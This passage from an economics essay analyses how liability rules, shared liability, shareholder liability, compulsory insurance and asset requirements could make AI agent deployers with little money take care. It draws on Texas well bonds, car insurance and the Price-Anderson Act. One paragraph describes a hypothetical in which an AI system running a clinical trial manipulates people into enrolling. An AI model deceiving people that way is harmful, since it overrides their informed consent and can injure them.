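Victims of the $5m firm would be better off on average, even though a firm that met the lower standard would owe them nothing. Their expected uncompensated loss would fall from $1.8m to about $1.3m. The firm would have no more incentive to launch than before, because the tests would cost it about as much as the liability they replaced.

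Giving poorer firms an easier standard would require courts to know how much money each firm had, and would reward firms for having little. A rich company could get the easier standard by moving its agent into a small subsidiary. Courts could avoid these problems by setting one standard for everybody, and Ganuza and Gomez show that the best single standard depends on how wealth is spread across the population. Suppose some deployers have $5m and the rest can pay in full. Lowering the standard to $0.2m for all of them would reduce total costs only if the poor firms made up more than about 43% of deployers. Below that share, the loss of care among the rich firms would outweigh the gain among the poor ones.

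### Making richer companies share the bill

Another approach is to collect from a company that does business with the poor firm. Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, models a company that hires a contractor to prevent accidents. The company cannot see how hard the contractor tries and does not know whether the contractor could pay a fine. If the company sets the contract terms, the contractor takes less care as the contractor's share of the fine rises. A regulator that wanted to minimize accidents would therefore charge the whole fine to the company.

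Suppose a court finds the $5m firm and its model provider equally responsible for the $50m accident and orders each to pay $25m. The firm can pay only $5m, so the two would lose $30m in total, and the tests would save them exactly as much as the tests cost. If the provider owed the full $50m, the tests would save $1.5m, and the provider would have a good reason to make them a condition of using its model. Joint and several liability, which lets victims collect the whole sum from any of the responsible parties, has much the same effect, but many American states have restricted it.

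Pommey finds that when the contractor has most of the bargaining power, putting the whole penalty on the company may produce more care than is efficient, and that the regulator should then reduce the total penalty.

Parent companies are the best candidates for shared liability because they already control their subsidiaries and can find out what precautions those subsidiaries take. Making parents liable again would probably reverse some of the increase in pollution that followed the *Bestfoods* ruling. But a parent could respond by selling the dangerous business to an independent firm, as the owners of old oil wells do.

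In 1995 the economist Rohan Pitchford showed that making lenders liable for their borrowers' accidents can cause more accidents. Ganuza and Gomez explain in their review of this work that a liable lender charges more interest, so the borrower gains less by avoiding an accident.

Suppose a firm will be worth $42m at the end of the year and owes $10m to a lender that ranks ahead of accident victims. The owners have $32m to lose. Tests costing $0.9m would cut the chance of an accident from 4% to 1%, which reduces the owners' expected loss by $0.96m, so they run the tests. Now suppose that an accident would do $500m of harm, and that the law makes the lender pay the $468m that the firm cannot. Even if the lender expected the firm to run the tests, it would need about $4.7m in extra interest to cover a 1% chance of that bill. It can collect this interest only if there is no accident, so the interest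 comes out of what the owners would otherwise keep and leaves them with about $27m to lose. The tests would now reduce their expected loss by only $0.82m, which is less than the tests cost. The owners skip them, and the chance of an accident rises from 1% to 4%.

Pitchford's problem arises because the lender cannot see whether the firm is careful. A lender that could see this would make the tests a condition of the loan. Ohlrogge's earlier work on environmental claims suggests that some lenders can see it. Limiting the lender's liability also helps. A lender that owed at most $100m would need only about $1m in extra interest, and the owners would still run the tests. Some of the later models that Ganuza and Gomez review also support partial liability, while others support full liability if the lender has enough bargaining power.

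Few AI startups have bank loans, so model providers are the companies most likely to share the startups' liability. A provider's fee could play the same role as interest does in Pitchford's argument. But a provider can often see more than a bank can, because the agent sends its requests to the provider's model. The provider could limit the number of networks an untested agent controls or cut off a customer whose agent behaves dangerously.

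The provider might also refuse good customers. Even after the tests, a provider liable for the $45m that the small firm could not pay would expect to lose $0.45m a year, more than the $0.3m it earns from that firm. It could raise its price if the agent were valuable enough to the firm. But a provider that could not tell careful startups from careless ones might sell only to large companies. Boyd and Ingberman found in 1997 that extended liability can distort the choice of business partners in this way, favouring bigger firms over smaller or more specialised ones.

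### Making shareholders pay

The owners may have money that victims cannot reach. In 1991 Hansmann and Kraakman proposed that shareholders should pay whatever their company could not pay its tort victims, in proportion to their shares. Suppose a venture fund owns 60% of the $5m firm and a founder with $1m in savings owns the rest. After the $50m accident, the fund would owe $27m of the $45m shortfall. The founder would owe $18m but could pay only $1m. Victims would receive $33m instead of $5m. The owners would have enough at stake to make the tests worthwhile, and the fund would have a strong reason to insist on them.

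Banks provide some evidence that this works. Before the 1930s, shareholders of many American banks had double liability, meaning that if the bank failed, they could lose their investment and also owe up to the face value of their shares. Benjamin Esty found in 1998 that banks under stricter liability rules held fewer risky assets and were less likely to buy more when their net worth fell. Felipe Aldunate and colleagues compared about 4,200 state-regulated banks in neighbouring states during the Great Depression. Banks whose shareholders had ordinary limited liability got into distress 29% more often than those whose shareholders had extra liability.

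Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied bankers in nineteenth-century New England, where new laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors. Bankers who married after the change had less family wealth to lose than those who had married before it, and their banks borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. Comparing bankers by when they married largely avoids the problem that careful people might have preferred to own banks in states with strict rules.

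These studies are good evidence that owners and managers take fewer risks when their own wealth is exposed. But they measured losses to banks and their depositors, not accidents that hurt strangers. Double liability also added only a limited amount to what shareholders could lose. If the $5m firm's shareholders had invested $5m, double liability would raise their stake to only $10m, far short of the $30m at which testing pays.

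Full liability would be harder to enforce. Joseph Grundfest objected in 1992 that shares would move to investors whose wealth American courts could not reach. California made shareholders liable in proportion to their holdings until 1931, and its companies still attracted investors, but investors can now move money abroad more easily. A venture fund could also hold each startup through a separate company with no other assets, so courts would have to trace liability through several layers of owners.

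The proposal would be hardest on owners who are already too cautious. The founder with $1m in savings and a company worth $45m to her would deploy a tested agent only if it was worth at least about $2.7m. If an accident could also cost her all but $100,000 of her savings, that minimum would rise to about $3.8m. The efficient minimum is at most $1.8m. Exempting founders' homes and savings while still collecting from funds would avoid much of this problem but leave victims somewhat worse off.

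### Punitive damages for near misses

Some disasters would be too large for any owner, lender or provider to pay for. Weil would use smaller incidents to charge developers for these risks in advance. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and manipulates people into taking part when it cannot recruit enough participants honestly. Some suffer serious side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries, but the incident would also show that the developer had released a system that would deceive people and might have done far more harm in another setting. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for that larger risk.

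If a disaster would do harm *H*, and *N* near misses happen for every disaster, charging *H*/*N* for each near miss makes the developer pay for the whole risk on average. With 1,000 near misses for every $2tn disaster, the charge is $2bn, which the largest labs could pay, but with only ten it is $200bn, which would strain even them. Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses are rare, governments may need to approve models before release, as the American drug regulator does with medicines.

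The same arithmetic could apply to the $5m firm. Suppose that for every accident there are ten near misses, in which staff stop a faulty update just in time. An untested agent would then have a 40% chance of a near miss each year, and a tested one a 10% chance. If each near miss cost the firm $5m, the tests would save it an average of $1.5m a year, more than the $0.9m they cost, so it would run them. Of the rules considered here, only this one could make a firm with $5m run all the tests without taking money from anybody else.

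But it would also bankrupt one careful firm in ten each year over an incident that hurt nobody. If the firm had $40m of continuation value and could not raise $5m to pay the charge, its owners would launch only an agent worth more than about $5.4m, nearly four times the efficient minimum when rivals would take over the business. Firms would also have a strong reason to hide near misses, as Cruise hid details of its 2023 accident. Investigators learn a great deal from near misses, so hiding them could make later accidents more likely.

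Courts would also have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that had never happened, and Weil wants researchers to develop methods for this. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. A near miss that did $100,000 of harm could therefore rarely lead to more than $900,000 in punitive damages, however large the disaster that might have happened.

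### Whether liability discourages useful products

Strict liability can stop a firm from releasing a product that would benefit society if others receive much of the benefit. In response to worries about innovation, Weil argues that liability slows a product only when its expected harm begins to rival its benefits, which is when society should want developers to hesitate. This is true if the developer receives all the benefits. But suppose a tested agent is worth $3m to society and has an expected social cost of $1.4m, while the firm earns only $1m because clients and imitators get the rest. A strictly liable firm would shelve the agent, even though releasing it would leave society $1.6m better off.

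Evidence suggests that liability's effect on innovation depends on how large the liability is. In 1993 Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturing industries, using insurance data to measure the cost of product liability. Low and moderate costs were associated with more research and more new products, presumably because firms looked for safer designs, while very high costs were associated with less of both. At the average level, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The comparison cannot fully rule out other differences between industries as an explanation, but it is evidence against the simple claim that more liability means less innovation.

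A second study is more worrying for AI because it shows what happened when a small manufacturer could not pay. Vitek, a Texas company, made jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. Many of the implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which won most of the cases but spent far more defending them than it had earned from the material. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

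Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these events. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others. The suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly, so a study of only the companies being sued would have missed the harm to firms that needed the suppliers' materials, including firms whose implants were safe.

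Model providers resemble DuPont in that they sell an input to many small firms that could not pay for a serious accident. If victims could always collect from the provider, it might stop serving startups in medicine or network maintenance. But providers would lose much more by withdrawing than DuPont did, because selling access to models is a large part of their business and implants were a trivial part of DuPont's. They would probably first raise prices, require inspections and limit use. Liability that depended on the provider's own conduct, such as ignoring evidence that a customer's agent was dangerous, would give it less reason to leave than automatic liability for every customer's mistakes.

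In 1998, Congress responded to the implant shortage by protecting most suppliers of materials from these lawsuits. Protecting model providers in the same way would keep models available to startups, but victims of the $5m firm would again have only $5m to share.

### European law in December 2026

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under it, so it would not help the businesses whose networks failed. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that companies that sell an AI agent under their own brand will have to pay for harm to people but not for money those people lose.

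A person injured by a small company's AI product would have a better chance of being compensated, because the directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable and lets victims claim the full amount from any company responsible. If the model itself was defective, the victim could claim from its provider, but not if the small company had simply used a sound model badly. The directive also allows member states to set up schemes that compensate victims of insolvent companies, but doesn't require them to.

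The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that a careless company had caused the harm. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, argued for a new law in an interview, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). The withdrawn directive would have helped victims of companies that can pay but are hard to sue, but it would not have increased the amount that a company with $5m could pay.

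### American law and proposals

In the United States, victims still rely mainly on existing liability law. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better than new rules. She also reports that few precedents settle whether the developer or the deployer should pay when an agent causes harm. If courts usually hold the deployer liable, victims of small firms will often go uncompensated.

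The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a bill from Durbin and Hawley, would make developers liable for defective AI products. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the courts' reach, a victim could recover from the deployer instead. If the developer were solvent and in court, the judge would dismiss from the case a deployer that had neither substantially modified nor misused the system.

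This protects people harmed by a small developer's model when a large company deploys it. It does less for victims of the $5m firm, because the provider would have to cover a bankrupt deployer's liability only if the provider's model was defective. But the bill would also void contract terms that unreasonably limit liability, perhaps including the caps in AI providers' standard terms. The $5m firm might then recover far more than $0.3m from its provider, and its victims could claim some of that money in bankruptcy. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, the bill would also apply to lawsuits over harm that happened before it passed. That could compensate more victims, but it could not change the precautions taken before the harm.

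In *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, Graham (2026) reports that Hawley has another bill, with Senator Chris Murphy, that would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. The bill includes criminal liability, which could influence people whose companies cannot pay, because a founder can go to prison however little money the firm has. Criminal liability could also frighten founders who are already too cautious, especially if they could not tell in advance what would be a crime.

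Several other proposals would change who is liable without asking whether they can pay:

- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. It would help victims of a poor deployer when the developer is rich, but not when the developer is poor too.
- The draft Trump America AI Act would impose a duty of care on both developers and deployers, as Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes. The $5m firm would probably ignore the duty if meeting it cost more than $0.2m.
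- A separate Senate draft would set a duty of care for AI firms and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It would also let the government block unsafe models, which would work even against a developer with no money.
- The RISE Act would protect developers when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their tools, according to PYMNTS. This would leave patients and clients relying on the professional's own money and insurance.

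Bills that have not passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers and are preparing new legislation on AI liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026).

Illinois considered one bill to limit AI developers' liability and another to expand it. Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) describes a bill to protect frontier developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. Such harms include at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn in property damage, according to a Wired report quoted by Miller (2026) in *It's just a bill*. OpenAI supported the bill. It would require developers to publish a safety plan, but experts interviewed by Fortune (2026) called the requirements weak and thought the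 bill unlikely to pass. The bill would shield the richest defendant in cases where a small deployer could pay almost none of the damages. A rival bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable when their models seriously harm children.

Illinois did pass a different law, SB 315. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) describes it as similar to California's and New York's laws on frontier AI safety. California's relies on published safety plans, incident reports and fines, and does not create a new right for victims to claim damages. (Engine lobbies for startups, and worries that rules written for the largest developers will also burden the companies that build on their models.)

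Other states are considering a range of rules. A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes proposals for joint liability between developers and deployers, which would help victims whenever either could pay. It also describes safe harbours, which protect companies that follow recognised risk-management practices. A safe harbour could reassure firms that are too cautious. Ganuza and Gomez's argument implies that it could also make poor firms more careful, but only if qualifying cost them less than the small amount they stood to lose.

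Courts may get more guidance from the American Law Institute (ALI), a body of judges, lawyers and academics whose work courts often follow. Its Council approved a project on AI in October 2024, according to the American Law Institute's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, and its advisers were scheduled to meet in June 2026 to discuss a draft. The project aims to derive principles from existing tort law for deciding who is responsible when AI causes harm. Mark Geistfeld, who raised the insurance objection to strict liability, co-leads the project. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* features an article that defends negligence, with qualifications, as the main rule for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many AI products run.

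The project covers only bodily injury and property damage, so it would probably not help businesses that lost sales while their networks were down. Where it applies, it could help victims of a deployer with too little money to compensate them if courts used it to also hold a richer developer responsible.

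## Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

Liability rules make a firm pay after an accident, when it may have little money left. Governments can instead make a firm show beforehand that it could pay. They can require it to hold liability cover of a set amount before engaging in an activity (compulsory insurance) or to hold a set amount of its own assets (a minimum asset requirement). In the United States, drivers, builders, banks and companies that transport hazardous waste often face such rules.

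### A premium in place of a rare loss

The $5m firm would not choose to insure against the $50m accident, because most of the premium would protect strangers. Suppose the firm is strictly liable, the law requires $50m of cover, and insurers charge what they expect to pay out. An insurer that can verify the tests charges $2.0m for an untested agent and $0.5m for a tested one. The tests cost $0.9m and lower the premium by $1.5m, so the firm runs them. Testing and insurance together cost $1.4m, so the firm launches only agents worth more than that. Both decisions are efficient, although the firm still has only $5m. Its owners could escape most of a $50m judgment through bankruptcy, but they have to pay the premium whether or not an accident happens.

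Some firms that could not cover the damage from an accident would buy insurance even if the law did not require it. If an accident would cost the owners $5m in assets and $200m in continuation value, a $0.5m policy protects them from a 1% chance of losing $205m. As long as an accident would not drive their clients away, they would then launch any agent worth more than $1.4m, rather than only those worth more than $2.95m. Insurance can therefore lead an overly cautious firm to take more risks. With fair premiums and verified tests, risk-neutral owners gain from full cover once their assets and continuation value together exceed $50m, so a legal duty to insure mainly affects firms with less to lose.

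### When insurers cannot check the tests

An insurer that cannot tell whether an agent has been tested has to charge the same premium either way. The $5m firm would then gain nothing from testing, so the insurer would assume that it skipped the tests and charge $2.0m. The duty to insure would still stop the firm from launching an agent worth only $0.3m. But it would also block agents worth between $1.4m and $2.0m, which would be worth launching if tested.

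Compulsory insurance might make richer firms less careful. An uninsured firm with $35m tests its agent because it would lose everything in an accident. If a policy pays the full $50m whatever the firm does, an accident costs the firm nothing and it stops testing. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else bears part of the loss.

Insurance can weaken the survival motive in the same way. The firm with $5m in assets and $40m of continuation value ran the tests because an accident would have ended the business. If an insurer pays the victims, the business survives and the tests save the owners nothing. But if insurers refuse to renew the policy after an accident, the firm has to close for lack of compulsory cover, so the owners again have $40m to lose. The tests then reduce their expected loss by $1.2m (3% of $40m), which is enough to justify them. A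 duty to insure can therefore make some firms careful even if insurers can observe accidents but not tests.

Another remedy is compulsory insurance that covers only the damages still unpaid after victims have taken all the firm's assets, as Seshimo (2024) proposes in *Mandatory Residual Tort Liability Insurance and Compensation Reserves*. The $35m firm would still test, because it would still lose everything in an accident. The $5m firm would have a reason to raise more money, because with $30m or slightly more at stake, it could convince an insurer that it would test, and its expected yearly cost would fall from $2.0m to about $1.4m.

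In Seshimo's model, companies sell enough shares to build a reserve that covers the largest liability they expect. The example suggests that whether a company would do this depends on the cost of holding the reserve. The $5m firm would need to raise about $25m more, which would be worthwhile only if holding that money cost investors less than $0.6m a year, or 2.4% of the amount raised. Venture investors usually hope for much higher returns than a safe reserve would earn, so many startups would probably prefer to pay the higher premium.

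### Requiring assets instead of insurance

A $30m asset requirement would also ensure that every firm allowed to launch an agent tested it, since testing pays for itself once a firm has that much to lose. But the rule would stop the firm with $5m in assets from launching even an agent worth $3m. Without the rule, that firm would launch the agent untested, and society would still gain $1.0m after subtracting the expected harm.

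| Rule | Firm with $5m | Firm with $35m |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | Skips tests, launches agents worth over $0.2m | Tests, launches agents worth over $1.25m |
| Full $50m policy, insurer verifies tests | Tests, launches agents worth over $1.4m | Tests, launches agents worth over $1.4m |
| Full $50m policy, insurer cannot verify tests | Skips tests, launches agents worth over $2.0m | Skips tests, launches agents worth over $2.0m |
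| $30m of the firm's own assets | Cannot launch | Tests, launches agents worth over $1.25m |

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) analysed this trade-off for people who differ in wealth and in how much they gain from a risky activity. An asset requirement at any level is worthwhile only if the average gain is less than the expected harm when nobody takes care, which is $2.0m in the example. If most agents were worth $3m to their deployers, even careless deployers would do more good than harm on average, and excluding the poorest deployers would be a mistake.

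Shavell also shows that the best asset requirement is always lower than the harm. A firm with $49m would test its agent and launch it if it was worth more than $1.39m, slightly below the efficient minimum of $1.4m. Launching an agent worth between those amounts would cost society at most $0.01m, while a $50m requirement would prevent the firm from launching any of its good agents.

When insurers can observe care, the best insurance requirement does better than the best asset requirement. Shavell considers the usual insurance rule, which lets people count their own assets towards the required amount. A premium costs far less than holding the full amount in assets, so requiring insurance excludes fewer worthwhile projects. People who buy insurance also take more care than their own assets would lead them to take. Some people still cannot afford the premium for full cover, so the best required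 amount may be less than the harm. Shavell is less worried about companies, which may be able to borrow against future profits.

When insurers cannot observe how much care deployers take, either compulsory insurance or a minimum capital requirement can be better. Insurance is better if care does little to reduce the risk, because the rule then mainly needs to discourage activities that are not worth their risk. A premium can do this without excluding everyone who lacks large assets.

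Shavell gives an example in which compulsory insurance works worse than a minimum asset requirement. An accident does 100 of harm, and a precaution costing 2.49 would cut its probability from 15% to 10%. Half the people have 50 to lose and take the precaution, since it saves them 2.50. The others have only 20 to lose and do not. An asset requirement of 50 excludes the careless group. An insurance requirement would have to be about 87 to discourage them, and the people with 50 would also have to buy cover. After paying a premium of about 3.7, they would have only about 46 to lose, so the precaution would save them only 2.3 and they would stop taking it. Pitchford found the same effect when liable lenders charge more interest. But in Shavell's example the precaution was worth only 0.01 more than it cost to the people who took it, so even a very small premium would have made them stop.

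These arguments concern harm to strangers. If the victims are a firm's customers and understand the risk, they already pay less for a dangerous product, and Shavell thinks financial requirements tend to do more harm than good in that case. A duty to insure the network agent is therefore easier to justify for damage to other businesses than for damage to well-informed clients.

Governments may adopt these rules mainly to compensate victims. Shavell is sceptical of that justification, citing a survey of the American tort system that found victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, with the rest going to lawyers and others. He thinks the better argument for the rules is that they can prevent accidents.

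### When care limits the damage

Shavell assumes that care makes accidents less likely. In *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, Kim and Koh (2019) found that if care instead makes accidents less harmful, the best asset requirement may be much stricter.

In the earlier example, releasing updates in stages reduced the harm from an accident from $50m to $20m, but only firms with at least $30m in assets had a reason to do it. A regulator who sees that careful firms cause $20m accidents might require every firm to hold $20m in assets. A firm with $25m would meet that requirement but still have no reason to release updates in stages, so an accident would still cause $50m in harm.

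The best requirement can therefore exceed the harm that a careful firm would cause, and may even exclude every firm that would not take care. In the example, a firm with just under $30m launches any agent worth more than about $1.2m (4% of $30m), and its expected harm is $2.0m. If these agents are worth less than $2.0m on average, the best requirement is $30m.

Shavell found that the best asset requirement always admits some people who could not pay in full. His result differs from Kim and Koh's because people who are slightly short of money take only slightly too little care in his model, whereas in theirs they take none, so admitting them can do a lot of damage.

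Kim and Koh nevertheless agree with Shavell that letting people meet the requirement with insurance is better than a pure asset rule, but they reach this conclusion by assuming away moral hazard. In their model, an insured person keeps any cover left after paying the victims, and so has a reason to limit the damage. Real liability insurers pay only for the actual loss, so they would have to check that a deployer released its updates in stages, or charge it less for doing so.

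### Oil and gas bonds in Texas

The most detailed evidence that financial requirements prevent harm comes from oil and gas wells. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studied a Texas law that replaced a partial requirement from 1991 with a stronger one: all operators had to provide financial security, usually a bond, before renewing their annual licences. A bond is a promise by a financial company, called a surety, to pay if the operator fails to meet its obligations, such as plugging its wells.

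Legislators passed the law in June 2001, and it took effect in March 2002. Each operator had to comply at its next licence renewal, in a month the state had assigned. For a year, some operators needed bonds while similar operators did not yet, so Boomhower could compare their output in the same month. Operators with different renewal months had been about the same size beforehand, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*.

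A fifth of Texas operators had less than about $27,000 in annual revenue, while another fifth had more than $1m. The smallest operators were the most likely to leave when the bonds became compulsory.

| Operators by size | Left per year, 1998–2001 average | Left in the year from March 2002 | Abandoned wells per 100 leases, before | Abandoned wells per 100 leases, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 11.9% | 28.3% | 14.2 | 5.4 |
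| Second fifth | 9.4% | 22.1% | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| Middle fifth | 7.7% | 13.5% | 6.1 | 1.1 |
| Fourth fifth | 6.0% | 9.2% | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| Largest fifth | 5.6% | 7.1% | 2.1 | 0.5 |

The figures for abandoned wells cover operators that left the industry, since these might leave wells unplugged. The changes in the two largest groups were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. Across all sizes, departing operators abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. Boomhower estimates that an abandoned well causes roughly $120,000 of damage, mostly from the risk of polluted groundwater, and warns that this figure depends on many strong assumptions. By that estimate, the fall in abandoned wells avoided about $19m of damage a year.

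The smallest 80% of operators cut their oil and gas production by about 5% when they had to get a bond. Licence renewals in other years had no measurable effect, so the renewal itself was not the cause. Many wells changed operators instead of closing. Among the smallest 60% of operators, 15.6% of leases moved to an unrelated operator that year, compared with 9.0% in the years on either side. For their better-quality leases, the share rose from 3.9% to 12.8%. Most of the production that small operators gave up went to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production stopped, but Boomhower thinks the harm from that production may have exceeded its benefits.

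Violations of water-protection rules fell by about a third per lease among the smallest 80% of operators, with no meaningful change among the largest. Blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well, fell by 69% relative to the number of active drilling rigs. These results are less certain than those on output because they come from comparing the whole state before and after June 2001. Boomhower therefore also compared the state with neighbouring Louisiana, which had not changed its law. The estimated fall in blowouts shrank to 51%, while the results for departures and abandoned wells hardly changed.

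The law seems to have worked partly by making operators more careful and partly by removing careless ones. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the price of cover depended on an operator's finances and safety record, and the operators with the worst records left. Speaking for the oil industry, Emerick (2025) explained in *Testimony of Douglas R. Emerick* that a surety, unlike an ordinary insurer, demands repayment from the operator if it has to pay. A bankrupt operator cannot repay, so the surety has strong reasons to choose its customers carefully. It examines their accounts and often demands collateral in advance.

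Texas's bond requirements for oil and gas wells have since fallen behind the cost of plugging them. McFarland noted in *RRC Sunset Review Part III* that legislators had last revised the bond amounts in 1991. Operators that bond wells individually must post $2 per foot of depth, while the regulator estimated in 2024 that plugging cost about $16 per foot on average, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas’s orphaned well count continues to grow*. Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* that the bill for dealing with the state's abandoned wells has reached a record $202m.

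Raising a requirement suddenly can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. When Texas considered requiring larger bonds from well operators, its regulator warned that more operators might at first abandon their wells because they could not afford the bonds, according to a Texas Legislature analysis. A new duty to insure AI agents could put some deployers out of business and leave their clients running agents that nobody maintained. Governments could reduce this risk by applying the duty to new agents first.

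The Texas results show that a financial requirement can improve safety without shutting down an industry. But Texas already licensed every operator and kept records of where the wells were, how much they produced and which operators had broken the rules. Few governments have comparable records of AI agents, so they would find it harder to tell who needed cover. Plugging a well is also a familiar job that every operator must eventually do, while a deployer may never cause the accident it is covered for.

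### Why car insurance had a different effect

Compulsory car insurance does not seem to have made drivers more careful. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied American states from 1970 to 1998, a period when most began requiring drivers to have insurance. The laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%.

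Cohen and Dehejia used the changes in insurance that followed the new laws, because more dangerous roads might encourage people to buy insurance, which would make a simple comparison of insurance and deaths misleading. They estimated that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers led to about 2% more traffic deaths. Drivers who bought insurance because of the law apparently became less careful, even though they were also risking their own lives.

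On those figures, a typical law should have raised deaths by about 5%. But when Cohen and Dehejia measured the effect of the laws on deaths directly, they found no clear change. They suggest that people who still drove without insurance became more careful because they were now breaking the law. If so, the laws may not have made the roads more dangerous overall, even though insurance made some drivers less safe. A later study, *On the Road Again*, found that increases in states' minimum required cover were associated with higher death rates between 1982 and 2006.

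The different results in Texas make sense given how the cover changed the consequences of being careless. A car insurer can see a driver's past accidents but not whether she is looking at her phone. Once insured, she is less likely to lose her savings in a lawsuit, and her premium may rise only after an accident. An oil operator with a bad record could be refused a bond and would then lose its licence, while an operator with a bond had to repay any money the surety paid out. The bonds also drove out many of the operators most likely to abandon wells, whereas most uninsured drivers could probably afford a basic policy and keep driving.

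Compulsory cover for AI could resemble either case. An insurer that inspected the network agent's tests would have the same reason as a surety to turn careless firms away. An insurer that sold every deployer the same policy after a short questionnaire would leave them with less reason to be careful than before, particularly those with savings or a valuable future to protect.

### Nuclear power and the Price-Anderson Act

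Some accidents are too large for one company and its insurer to cover. The Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957, addresses this by making nuclear plants share the cost. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover for reactors of normal commercial size:

- Each plant site must have $500m of private liability insurance, the most that insurers currently offer.
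- If the damage exceeds $500m, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the rest equally, up to about $158m per reactor. A 5% surcharge can raise this to about $166m.

Together these layers provide about $16.3bn. The owners do not have to set aside money for the second layer in advance, and each pays at most $24.7m per reactor a year, so collecting the full $158m per reactor would take more than six years. In return for paying, the industry gets a limit on its liability. Congress would have to decide whether to compensate victims for losses above $16.3bn, and the Act does not specify where that money would come from.

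The private insurance is cheap for the amount it covers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1m in 2025. The insurance worked well after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left their homes, and eventually paid about $71m in claims and legal costs, well within the $140m then available in the first layer. No accident has yet tested the second layer.

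Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, because it protects the industry from the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90bn of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8bn. Supporters reply that victims have a guaranteed source of money and avoid a long dispute over fault, because owners must give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation.

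It is harder to establish whether the Act made plants safer. Suppose a precaution at one reactor would reduce the yearly chance of a $90bn accident by one in 10,000. The precaution would be worth $9m a year to society, but it would reduce the owner's expected payments into the second layer by only about $17,000 a year (one ten-thousandth of $166m). If the accident would also destroy a plant worth $5bn, the precaution would save the owner another $500,000 a year. The risk of losing the plant therefore gives the owner a much stronger reason to take care than the shared liability does.

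The same precaution would save the owners of the other 94 reactors a combined $1.6m or so a year in expected payments, three times what it would save the owner of the dangerous one. Sharing the cost of an accident weakens each owner's reason to be careful but gives them all a reason to inspect one another. In 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experts to inspect plants and grades the results.

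The Act does not deserve all the credit for this. The owners founded the institute after Three Mile Island had frightened the public and made stricter regulation likely, so they would have had reasons to police one another even if they had not shared the cost of accidents. Feinstein's study of safety violations at nuclear plants cannot settle how much credit the Act deserves, because he had no uninsured plants for comparison.

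The Act requires much less of small reactors. Those below 100 megawatts do not contribute to the second layer and need at most $74m of insurance. The federal government covers further damage up to a total of $560m. This makes it easier for new companies to enter the industry but leaves the public with most of the cost of a serious accident. An exemption for small AI deployers would have the same drawback, because the $5m firm can cause a $50m accident.

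Sharing liability would suit the frontier labs better than the thousands of companies that build on their models. A few labs with similar technology could judge whether one another's safety work was adequate, although they might be reluctant to show it to competitors. A small deployer in a pool of 10,000 would pay only a ten-thousandth of the cost of its own accident, and the others would have little reason to check how it tested its agent.

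## Whether insurers can cover AI risk

A duty to insure works only if an insurer will sell the policy. The insurer in the network agent example knew the chance of an accident, had enough money to pay for one and could verify the tests. Real insurers are much less sure of all three when a client uses AI.

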